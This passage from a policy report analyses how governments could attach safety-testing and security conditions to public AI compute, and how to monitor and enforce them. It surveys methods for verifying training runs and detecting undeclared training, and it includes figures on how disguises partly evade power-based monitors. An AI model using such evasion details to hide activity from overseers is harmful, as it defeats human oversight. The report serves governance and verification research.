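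Newer chips cost much more to rent. EconoTimes gave a November price of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200. South Korea's ministry expected to spend about $30 million per team on about 1,000 chips for the five-month third stage, or roughly $8 per chip-hour. At that price, it was probably lending B200s or something similar. When the competition began, the ministry treated one B200 as equal to two H100s. By that measure, 1,000 B200s provide about 2.5 × 10^25 operations a year. Renting them for a year at the November price would cost $83 million.

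The prize in the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge is harder to convert into GPU-hours. The estimate of 6.2 million counted only JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, leaving out two older machines, LUMI and Leonardo. Lemke and Schneider list peak speeds of 532 petaflops for LUMI and 306 for Leonardo, against 930 for JUPITER (one petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). If AI performance rose in line with those speeds, the two older machines would add the equivalent of 21,600 H100s and bring the prize to about 11 million GPU-hours. But those speeds are for scientific calculations, and older chips do relatively worse at AI training, so the true figure is probably between 6.2 and 11 million. The prize would then provide between 9 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and renting the same hours would cost $18–32 million.

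### Public machines and private data centres

Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The table compares some of its figures with those for public machines.

| Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| NAIRR's federally supported H100-class chips, combined | 1,360 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, China | 81,000 |
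| Large EU gigafactory, after expansion | 100,000 |
| Nscale's site in Sines, Portugal, projected for September 2027 | 470,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, US | About 1.2 million |
| Meta's Hyperion, US, projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million |

Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity, has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a figure derived from two others. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the Horinger site in China 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Other estimates for the largest site go up to 1.5 million. The largest site by electrical capacity is one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A large EU gigafactory will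 need 150 megawatts.

The seven planned gigafactories would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion, about half of what Colossus 2 has now. The private site in Sines, which Microsoft will use, should have more than twice the first-phase capacity of all seven combined. Portugal also wanted to host a gigafactory in Sines, so an AI company there could soon have a much larger private supplier nearby.

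Public projects are also slow compared with the growth of private ones. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a public machine planned at a tenth the size of the largest private site would be less than a hundredth the size of the largest one when it opened two years later. Quartz (2026) reported that the four largest cloud companies were on course to spend $600–700 billion on capital projects in 2026. The EU's planned €5 billion for gigafactories would cover about three days of that spending.

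### How much a frontier model needs

Leading models may need less computing than Grok 4 used. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations, and many far less. These included some models that had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, added that the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish wrote only "most".

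A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours, which would cost $207 million to rent. JUPITER could complete it in four months and Isambard-AI in about a year and a half, if they ran nothing else. Europe's public machines are large enough to train a model on the scale of many recent Claude models. But the programs divide the machines' time among hundreds of projects, so no developer gets close to this much compute.

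Paying for one training run would still give a government little influence over Anthropic, because final runs are only a small part of the company's spending, which also covers chips for experiments and for serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. The largest British allocation would cover less than an hour of that spending, the EU prize would cover four to seven hours, and funding for a complete run of 10^26 operations would cover about two days.

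To supply 5% of Anthropic's annual spending, a government would need to offer about $2 billion of computing time a year. At $2.95 per H100-hour, that is 77,000 H100s in constant use, or roughly the full capacity of a medium-sized gigafactory after expansion.

Better training methods will make small allocations of computing more important for safety, but they won't give governments much more bargaining power. If developers learn to get the same result with a third of the computing, the EU prize will be enough to train a much more capable model, but the same amount of computing will not become more expensive to rent as a result. A developer with the money to rent it will therefore accept no stricter terms than before, even though the government will have more reason to test the model.

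### Influence over four kinds of developer

Academics have the weakest alternatives to public computing power and will accept almost any condition they can meet. Requiring openness adds little because most academics publish anyway, but a university laboratory would rarely arrange a government safety test or pay for strong security on its own. Requiring testing and security could make a real difference at laboratories that train models on biological data. The host would have to help with the cost, since a research group cannot hire a security team in return for a few thousand hours of computing time.

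Influence over **start-ups** varies more. The 200 or so that applied to the UK's Sovereign AI Unit asked for an average of about 335,000 GPU-hours each, worth roughly $1 million. That is a lot of money for a company with a dozen staff, and most would probably accept a short test or a security audit to save it. They would be less willing to accept a duty to publish the weights, because the model may be the company's main asset. Among start-ups, the government has the least influence over those that have just raised money, which are often the ones investors consider most promising.

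**National champions** are companies that a government hopes will compete with the American and Chinese leaders, such as Domyn in Italy or LG AI Research in South Korea. They often have their own chips, so they may be more interested in prestige, public contracts and a place in the next funding program than in state computing power. Domyn had raised about $1.1 billion when it had a chance to use computing time worth $18–32 million. Naver did not take the chance to re-enter the Korean competition, although the ministry was offering chips. A government can influence these companies, but mainly because they want to stay on good terms with it.

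Frontier companies would lose almost nothing by refusing state-provided compute. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $25 billion in April 2026. If a new model raised that by 10%, a 30-day delay for government testing would cost the company about $200 million, some 50 times the value of the largest British allocation. The cost could be close to zero if the government tested the model while the company was preparing the launch, but a company would probably agree to that without free compute, as Anthropic and OpenAI already have in the United States.

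### What could increase the influence

Chips were scarce for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis described a run on GPUs at cloud providers in the spring, with H100 rental prices up 40%. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that they rose another 22% in a month, to $3.28 in early September, as companies that could not get newer chips rented older ones. Higher prices make free computing time more valuable, so developers will accept stricter conditions to get it. The same is true of companies that have money but can't find chips at any price.

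The shortage affects large developers less because they reserve capacity years ahead and can outbid most other customers. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of both Colossus sites, which belong to SpaceXAI, so a frontier company that is short of chips can apparently rent them even from a competitor.

Smaller developers could find compute harder to get as the largest companies expand. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It expected the leading developers' share to grow in 2026. If they bought most of the new supply, public programs would become more important to other developers. Governments could then ask more of start-ups, but would gain no more influence over the companies causing the shortage.

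The effect might also be temporary. According to the September article, H100 prices moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days. A start-up that accepted strict terms when chips were scarce might want to leave a few months later, when it could rent them cheaply.

A government can gain more influence by bundling computing power with something a developer cannot easily buy, such as land with a grid connection, research data or a contract to supply public services. Suppose a health ministry owns patient records that would be worth $20 million to a developer. If the developer must accept a safety test to use them, it has a much stronger reason to agree than $2 million of free computing would provide.

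In that example, most of the ministry's influence comes from the records, so it could attach the test to them and charge Tern for the chips. Bundling data with compute increases the influence of the compute itself only if the data can't be used elsewhere. If patient records may not leave a secure public machine, developers that want to use them can't rent chips elsewhere instead, and the host's access terms apply to all of them. The same is true of restricted scientific data at a national laboratory. Frontier companies may want such data too, so offering access to it is a more promising way to influence them than offering GPU-hours.

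If several governments adopted the same testing condition, a developer could not avoid it by moving between their compute programs. It could still buy compute from a commercial provider, so cooperation between governments does not raise the limit that the market price places on what they can demand.

Pooling public machines would give governments little more influence over leading developers. NAIRR, Isambard-AI, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 have about 35,000 H100-class chips between them. Running together for a year, these chips would provide slightly less computing than Grok 4 used. Renting them for that year would cost about $910 million, which is what Anthropic spends in eight days.

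The location of private chips matters more for frontier companies than public compute does. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for every other country. A joint rule for all large data centres in Europe, Britain and South Korea would miss most frontier training, although companies that wanted to build there would have to take it into account. The United States could do much more on its own through permits, land or legislation.

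Conditions are easiest to accept when a company is small. A start-up that keeps training records and sends its first model to an institute might continue after it can afford its own chips, because its staff are trained to do so and its customers expect it. Many biotechnology companies voluntarily followed NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, partly because those rules had become the accepted standard.

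There is no comparable evidence for compute yet. The biotechnology companies also faced possible legislation, and a company under commercial pressure might drop a safety practice as soon as its contract allowed. Frontier companies are also developing their own norms. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that the measure does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

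Public programs could help develop such a norm by asking every large project to report the same measurements. This would be a small burden on developers and would give governments information about companies that might later reach the frontier, but it would not require Anthropic or OpenAI to do anything.

### What reduces it

Strict conditions discourage the applicants with the best alternatives. Suppose two start-ups each ask for $1 million of computing time, and the state requires a test that delays release by a month. One start-up has just raised $50 million and is racing a competitor, so the delay would cost it $1.5 million. The other has little money and no close competitor, and would lose $100,000. The first would rent chips instead and release its model without the test, while the second, whose model may be less worrying to begin with, would accept the condition.

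Even when demand is high, attaching conditions to public compute could leave a program with weaker applicants. The Sovereign AI Unit could have lost half its applicants and still used all its hours, but the remaining applicants might have been weaker. A program could measure this effect fairly simply by telling applicants about a testing condition after they had registered, recording who withdrew, and later checking what those companies built elsewhere.

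Faster testing can also make the condition cheaper. If an institute promises to finish within a week and tests the model while the company prepares its launch, the first start-up's cost might fall from $1.5 million to below $350,000, which would give the start-up a reason to stay. A government can therefore ask for more without providing more chips.

Governments also compete for developers. A British start-up can apply for Isambard-AI, whose standard terms require users to make their results freely available, or for a EuroHPC machine, where ordinary industrial users can keep their models private. If both offer enough computing time, a start-up that plans to sell its model would prefer EuroHPC. If only one of the programs added a testing condition, users would have another reason to choose the other.

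Governments face limited competition from one another for small companies. NAIRR requires users to work through organisations in the United States, and only companies under EU control could enter the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Few start-ups would move abroad for $2 million of free computing. A government can therefore set somewhat stricter conditions than its neighbours without losing many domestic applicants.

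Countries compete much harder for the largest data centres because developers can choose between countries before they build. Epoch AI's list includes a site in the United Arab Emirates that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building for OpenAI. It was due to have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and should have 2 million by January 2028, more than three times the planned minimum for all seven EU gigafactories. A government that demanded a test of every model trained on its territory would have to consider whether companies could build their next site elsewhere.

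Public programs sometimes depend on the companies they might want to influence, which gives those companies power over the programs. OpenAI and Anthropic donate services to NAIRR, and SK Telecom and Naver Cloud rented chips to the Korean competition while competing in it. A ministry that relies on a company's chips will be reluctant to impose terms that might make the company withdraw. A government that owns its computers avoids this problem but still has to buy chips, mostly from Nvidia.

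## Monitoring and enforcing conditions after the computing power has been used

The duties that matter most for safety, such as submitting the finished model for testing and guarding its weights, fall due when the user has used all or nearly all of the allocation. Threatening to close the account then does little to deter violations, so the funder needs other ways to detect and punish them.

### When a developer keeps its promise

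A developer that cares only about money will comply with a condition when

C < q × (R + S)

- C is the cost of complying, including delay and lost sales
- q is the chance that the funder detects a breach and acts on it
- R is the value of the benefits that the funder can still withhold
- S is the cost of any other sanctions, such as damages or a ban from later programs

Many developers would comply anyway, out of principle or habit, so the test describes those who would not comply without enforcement. If a funder never acts on the breaches it finds, q is zero, however good its monitoring is.

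Suppose the start-up Tern receives computing time worth $2 million and accepts four duties: a security audit ($40,000), handing over its training records ($20,000), a test of the nearly finished model ($60,000) and a four-week test of the final model before release ($150,000). The chance of detecting a breach is 80%, and the other sanctions would cost Tern $100,000.

If Tern gets all its hours at once and all four duties fall due at the end, the funder has nothing left to withhold. Tern will break its promise, because ignoring the duties saves it $270,000 and its expected loss is 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000.

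Now suppose the funder releases the hours in four tranches of $500,000 and attaches one duty to the end of each.

| Duty due after | Cost of the duty | Computing time still to come | Expected loss from a breach | Does Tern comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tranche | $40,000 | $1.5 million | $1.28 million | Yes |
| Second tranche | $20,000 | $1 million | $880,000 | Yes |
| Third tranche | $60,000 | $500,000 | $480,000 | Yes |
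| Fourth tranche | $150,000 | None | $80,000 | No |

Tranches secure the first three duties but not the last, which is the most important. The funder could do most of the testing before it releases the fourth tranche. If the final check then took a week and cost Tern $50,000, Tern would comply with the last duty too.

Releasing hours in tranches stops a user from consuming the whole allocation before anyone checks. On 1,000 chips, Tern would use up its allocation in a month. The funder also does not have to prove a breach, because it can wait for a missing audit or test result before releasing more hours, as NIH does with missing papers. Tranches do not increase the computing time a user can lose, since a host that has granted all the hours at once can also close an account halfway through.

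Weak enforcement also affects who applies. If a program required open weights and releasing them would cost Tern $4 million in lost sales, Tern would turn down $2 million of computing time unless it planned to keep the weights closed. A start-up with that plan would accept the time, pay the $100,000 in sanctions and come out $1.9 million ahead.

### What a host can see

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, reports that compute providers already collect the main data needed for oversight (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)). On a public machine, this is roughly what the data can tell the host:

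| Record | What the host can learn | What it cannot learn from this record |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Who ran which program, when, and on how many chips | Whether the program did what the application described |
| Chip-hours | The most computing a training run could have used | What the finished model can do |
| Power use | Whether the chips were busy, and in what rhythm | Whether the work was AI or, say, a climate simulation |
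| Network traffic | How much data left the machine, and for where | Whether an encrypted file contained weights |
| Stored files | The weights and data, while they are on the machine | Whether copies exist elsewhere |

Hosts may use these records for more than billing. ACCESS, the US program for sharing research supercomputers, tells users that it uses logged information for monitoring and security. The Isambard terms let the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing suspend an account, and slow or halt a data transfer when it needs to protect its legitimate interests. In principle, the centre could halt a transfer to keep an untested model from leaving the machine, but it would have to act fast. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under a minute.

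Once the weights leave the host's systems, the host has no record of later fine-tuning or distillation, and the developer can give a copy to a partner or release the model under a different name. The funder can compare published weights with the version it tested, but if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the funder can only send the model questions and look for answers suspiciously similar to those of the tested version.

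Developers can make a model easier to recognise by marking it during training. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, lists watermarks and specially marked data among the methods that let someone later query a model for signs of its origin. The funder would have to require such a mark before training starts, and a developer that wanted to hide the model's origin might try to remove it.

### The researcher who mined bitcoin

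Misuse of the machine itself is much easier to catch. The March 2014 semiannual report by the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes a researcher who used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce coins then worth $8,000–10,000.

According to NSF OIG's *Closeout Memorandum*, one NSF-funded supercomputing centre noticed odd behaviour in a researcher's account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff cut the connection and at first suspected someone had broken into the account. The researcher told them the programs were part of a research project. The centre warned the other NSF-funded centres, and one of them found bitcoin mining when it reviewed the researcher's recent activity. The researcher's own university then found a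 third case, involving another digital currency.

A strange network connection prompted the search, and usage records then confirmed the misuse. The warning to other centres also mattered, because without it the second centre might have found nothing. Public AI programs could share warnings in the same way, especially within Europe, where a user can move between machines.

Both centres froze the accounts of the researcher's whole group. The researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF imposed a government-wide suspension. Investigators found too little evidence of unauthorised access for a criminal case. They recommended debarment and recovery of the costs, but NSF settled for a voluntary exclusion and community service.

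### Checking the training itself

Shavit worked out an early design for checking how a large model was trained without making the developer reveal its secrets. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed three measures:

- Each chip occasionally saves a hash of the piece of the model in its memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes.
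- The developer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. An inspector re-runs parts of the training to check that the transcript leads to the saved hashes.
- Governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can train on a hidden stockpile.

Inspectors would check a random sample of chips. If a share x of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that n inspections find at least one of them is

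1 − (1 − x)^n

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, inspectors need to check about 230 to have a 90% chance of finding some. Small runs are much harder to find because they involve fewer chips. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million H100s would take 77,200 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3's, about a third as large as Tern's, would take 2.4 million.

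Shavit presented this as a high-level design with unsolved problems, and it does not cover small fine-tuning runs or copied weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated logging weights on chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

A public host can skip the hardest parts of verification because it owns the chips and controls their software. It could require users to leave their checkpoints, code and data on the machine until the project ends, and then re-run a few randomly chosen stretches of the training run. Re-running 1% of Tern's training would take 7,000 GPU-hours, worth about $21,000. This would help establish that the model Tern submits for testing is the one it trained, not a harmless substitute.

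Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested a similar spot-check in *SciCheck*. The person training the model records a fingerprint of each batch of checkpoints in a tamper-evident ledger, and only afterwards learns which segments the verifier will re-run. By the same formula, if someone has fabricated 20% of the segments, checking ten of them catches the fraud 89% of the time. The whole method takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mostly because the verifier also trains a reference model. But the spot-check takes little computation and provided most of the accuracy, so a host might use it alone. Nguyen and colleagues used models with at most 500,000 parameters, and the method may work less well on models tens of thousands of times larger.

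Re-running segments on the public machine cannot reveal training elsewhere. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) partly addresses this with a certificate that the developer's own software produces during training. Anyone can later use the certificate to check whether the developer trained on a particular piece of data. In a test with a model of about 2 billion parameters, training took up to 19% longer. At that rate, Tern would need as many as 133,000 extra GPU-hours, worth about $390,000, which is more than the combined cost of its four duties. The practical version also assumes that a dishonest developer cannot forge or alter a protected program running on its own computers.

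Training can also be detected from electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for a regular rhythm in a whole site's power use, which occurs because thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day. Other computing tasks with a regular rhythm can also cause false alarms.

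*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on real hardware, though only on a single chip. A sensor on the chip's power cable measured the current, which the monitor compared with earlier recordings of permitted work. In a day's test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. However, if someone corrupts the reference recordings, it can miss later training without any sign of failure. A public host could avoid this problem on its own machine by making the recordings itself.

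Cryptographic proofs would need less trust than any of these methods, but *OVIG* describes them as still too resource-intensive and difficult for routine training of large models. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would preserve evidence for later checks but would not by itself show whether the work was allowed.

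| Method | Largest test so far | What a public funder could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Weight logging on chips | Design only | Checking training at commercial sites, if chipmakers cooperate |
| Re-running segments | Models with 500,000 parameters | Checking the model a user submits for testing |
| Training certificates | Models with 2 billion parameters | Checking the data used in training elsewhere |
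| Site power meter | Simulation | Finding undeclared training at a whole data centre |
| Current sensor | One chip | Finding undeclared training on a particular chip |

Most of this research is about detecting secret training by the operator of a data centre. The funder of a public computer has a different problem, because a user might continue their work on a commercial cloud, where the public computer's host has no sensors. The contract would have to require the user to choose a provider that allows monitoring.

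The simplest method may be to make it safe for employees to report a breach. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compared six approaches that states could use to check on one another. They considered whistleblower programs ready to implement, but expected that people could get around the technical approaches until research made substantial progress. A funder could require Tern to tell its staff about the conditions and let them contact the funder confidentially. Tern would find it difficult to hide a skipped safety test from all twelve of its employees, but it might find it easier to persuade them all to keep quiet, especially if they own shares.

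### Remedies and their weaknesses

Requiring a final report is the easiest way to monitor users after they have used their computing time, and Empire AI already refuses new allocations to teams that do not send one. The host can check the reported hours against its own logs but has to take the user's word for anything that happened outside its systems. Because the report is sent only once, it also misses later uses of a model, which may continue for years.

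The funder gets much more if the developer deposits the model's final checkpoint before the last hours of compute are released. It can then test the model without the developer's help and compare it with later releases. If the developer breaks a promise to publish, the funder can publish the deposited copy, as long as the contract gives it that right. Isambard's current terms would not give it that right, because the university acquires no intellectual property in a user's files. The deposited copy does not include improvements the developer makes later.

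With a performance bond, the developer puts up money in advance and gets it back when it has met its duties. The compliance test gives the minimum size:

Bond = C ÷ q − R − S

For Tern's four-week test, with no computing time left to withhold, the bond would have to be $150,000 ÷ 0.8 − $100,000, or $87,500. If the chance of detection fell from 80% to 40%, the bond would have to rise to $275,000. Better monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the amount a start-up has to put up. Bonds are hardest on the small companies that need free computing time most. Holding back part of a cash prize would have the same effect as a bond without requiring the company to find the money.

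Licence terms can extend duties to people who never signed the compute contract. The developer could publish its weights under a licence that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the same terms. But the developer normally owns the rights, so it would have to enforce the licence on the funder's behalf, and it is not settled whether copyright protects model weights at all. Someone who ignores the licence and shares the model anonymously is unlikely to face a lawsuit. If the model stays private, the funder should focus on the simpler risk that the company sells the model or itself. The contract can forbid a sale unless the buyer takes over the remaining duties.

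Excluding an offender from later calls for applications costs the funder almost nothing. It works well against universities and companies that expect to apply again, but the owners of a small company could close it and apply under another name. The exclusion should therefore cover the people who ran the company, and other public funders should apply it too.

The host can also sue, but courts normally award damages to compensate for a loss, and a university loses little money when a user skips a safety test. The contract could fix the sum owed for a breach in advance, which courts in England will enforce unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. For a dangerous model, a court order against release would be more useful than money, but the funder would have to learn of the planned release before it happened.

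Isambard's operators can change the access terms, and users accept the new version by continuing to use the machine. Former users no longer use the machine, so the operators probably could not add a duty for models that have already been moved off it. Any condition that applies after the computing has ended has to be in the original contract.

A developer cannot return computing time it has used, so a clawback has to be in money, and Tern may have spent its money on salaries. Demanding $2 million could bankrupt the company and leave nobody responsible for the model. A sliding scale of repayments, with the full amount reserved for deliberate concealment, would be more credible.

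### The CHIPS Act and Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States, is a much larger example of conditions that continue after the public money has been paid. Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding* describes the law's two restrictions backed by clawbacks. The first forbids recipients to materially expand their chip-making capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years, with some exceptions. The second forbids joint research or technology licensing with certain foreign entities if the technology raises national-security concerns. A recipient that breaches either restriction must repay the full subsidy plus interest.

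The Department of Commerce left itself more discretion over breaches of the expansion limit than over forbidden research or licensing. Its 2023 rule says that breaking the expansion limit "may result in" recovery of the full award (Federal Register (2023)). Companies must notify the department of certain transactions, and Dechert's *The U.S. Department of Commerce Finalizes the CHIPS Act's Guardrails* (2023) notes that the department can impose mitigation measures if they violate an agreement. For forbidden research or licensing, the department said it had no flexibility because the Act requires it to recover the full award, according to SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy. No recovery under either clause appears to have become public.

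The best-known case is the renegotiation of Intel's November 2024 funding agreement. The agreement paid the company as it met project milestones and required it to share with the government part of the projects' cash flow above certain thresholds. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, and $5.7 billion was still to come.

That month the government agreed to turn the unpaid grants, along with $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips, into an $8.9 billion purchase of Intel shares (Intel). Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) lists what happened to the conditions:

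| Removed | Kept |
|---|---|
| Project milestones | Limits on expanding in certain foreign countries |
| Sharing of cash flow | Limits on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities |
| Workforce rules beyond what the law requires | Ban on using the money for dividends or share buybacks |
| Most other restrictions | Limits on selling control of the company to prohibited buyers |

The trade publication Converge Digest reported that the deal eliminated the clawbacks on earlier grants. But according to Intel's filing, the company may still have to repay some or all of the money if it breaks one of the remaining conditions.

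The government paid out the $5.7 billion at once, so it could no longer withhold that money if Intel fell behind. In return it got about 10% of the company. The stake is passive, so it gives officials little power to make Intel finish a factory. The government also received a warrant to buy more shares on set terms if Intel's ownership of its contract-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years.

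The warrant is probably the most useful part of the deal for a compute program to copy. A funder could take a warrant in a start-up that it could exercise only if the company released a model without the promised test. The founders would then lose part of their company without the funder having to prove a financial loss, and the threat would last long after the computing time had run out. Warrants would not work for universities and would do little to deter a company close to failure.

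A lawsuit now challenges how the government obtained the shares. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents first reported by *WIRED*. According to Intel's notes of a call in August 2025, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against "thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, a shareholder, sued in April 2026, accusing the board of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. A hearing is due on 10 December 2026.

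A government that has not yet paid out a full award can therefore use the balance to demand new terms as well as to enforce the old ones. Jamison (2026), in *GAO Urges Commerce Department to Detail Plans for Semiconductor R&D Programs*, reports that Commerce has also cancelled one large award from the CHIPS research program and paused or ended others. A list of permitted grounds for withholding instalments and an independent reviewer would limit this power, just as they can protect users against arbitrary suspension.

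In July 2026 the Commerce Department openly made minority stakes a condition of $874 million in new funding for seven companies, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). Those companies could consider the condition before accepting the money, whereas Intel had already spent at least $7.9 billion on its subsidised projects when its terms changed.
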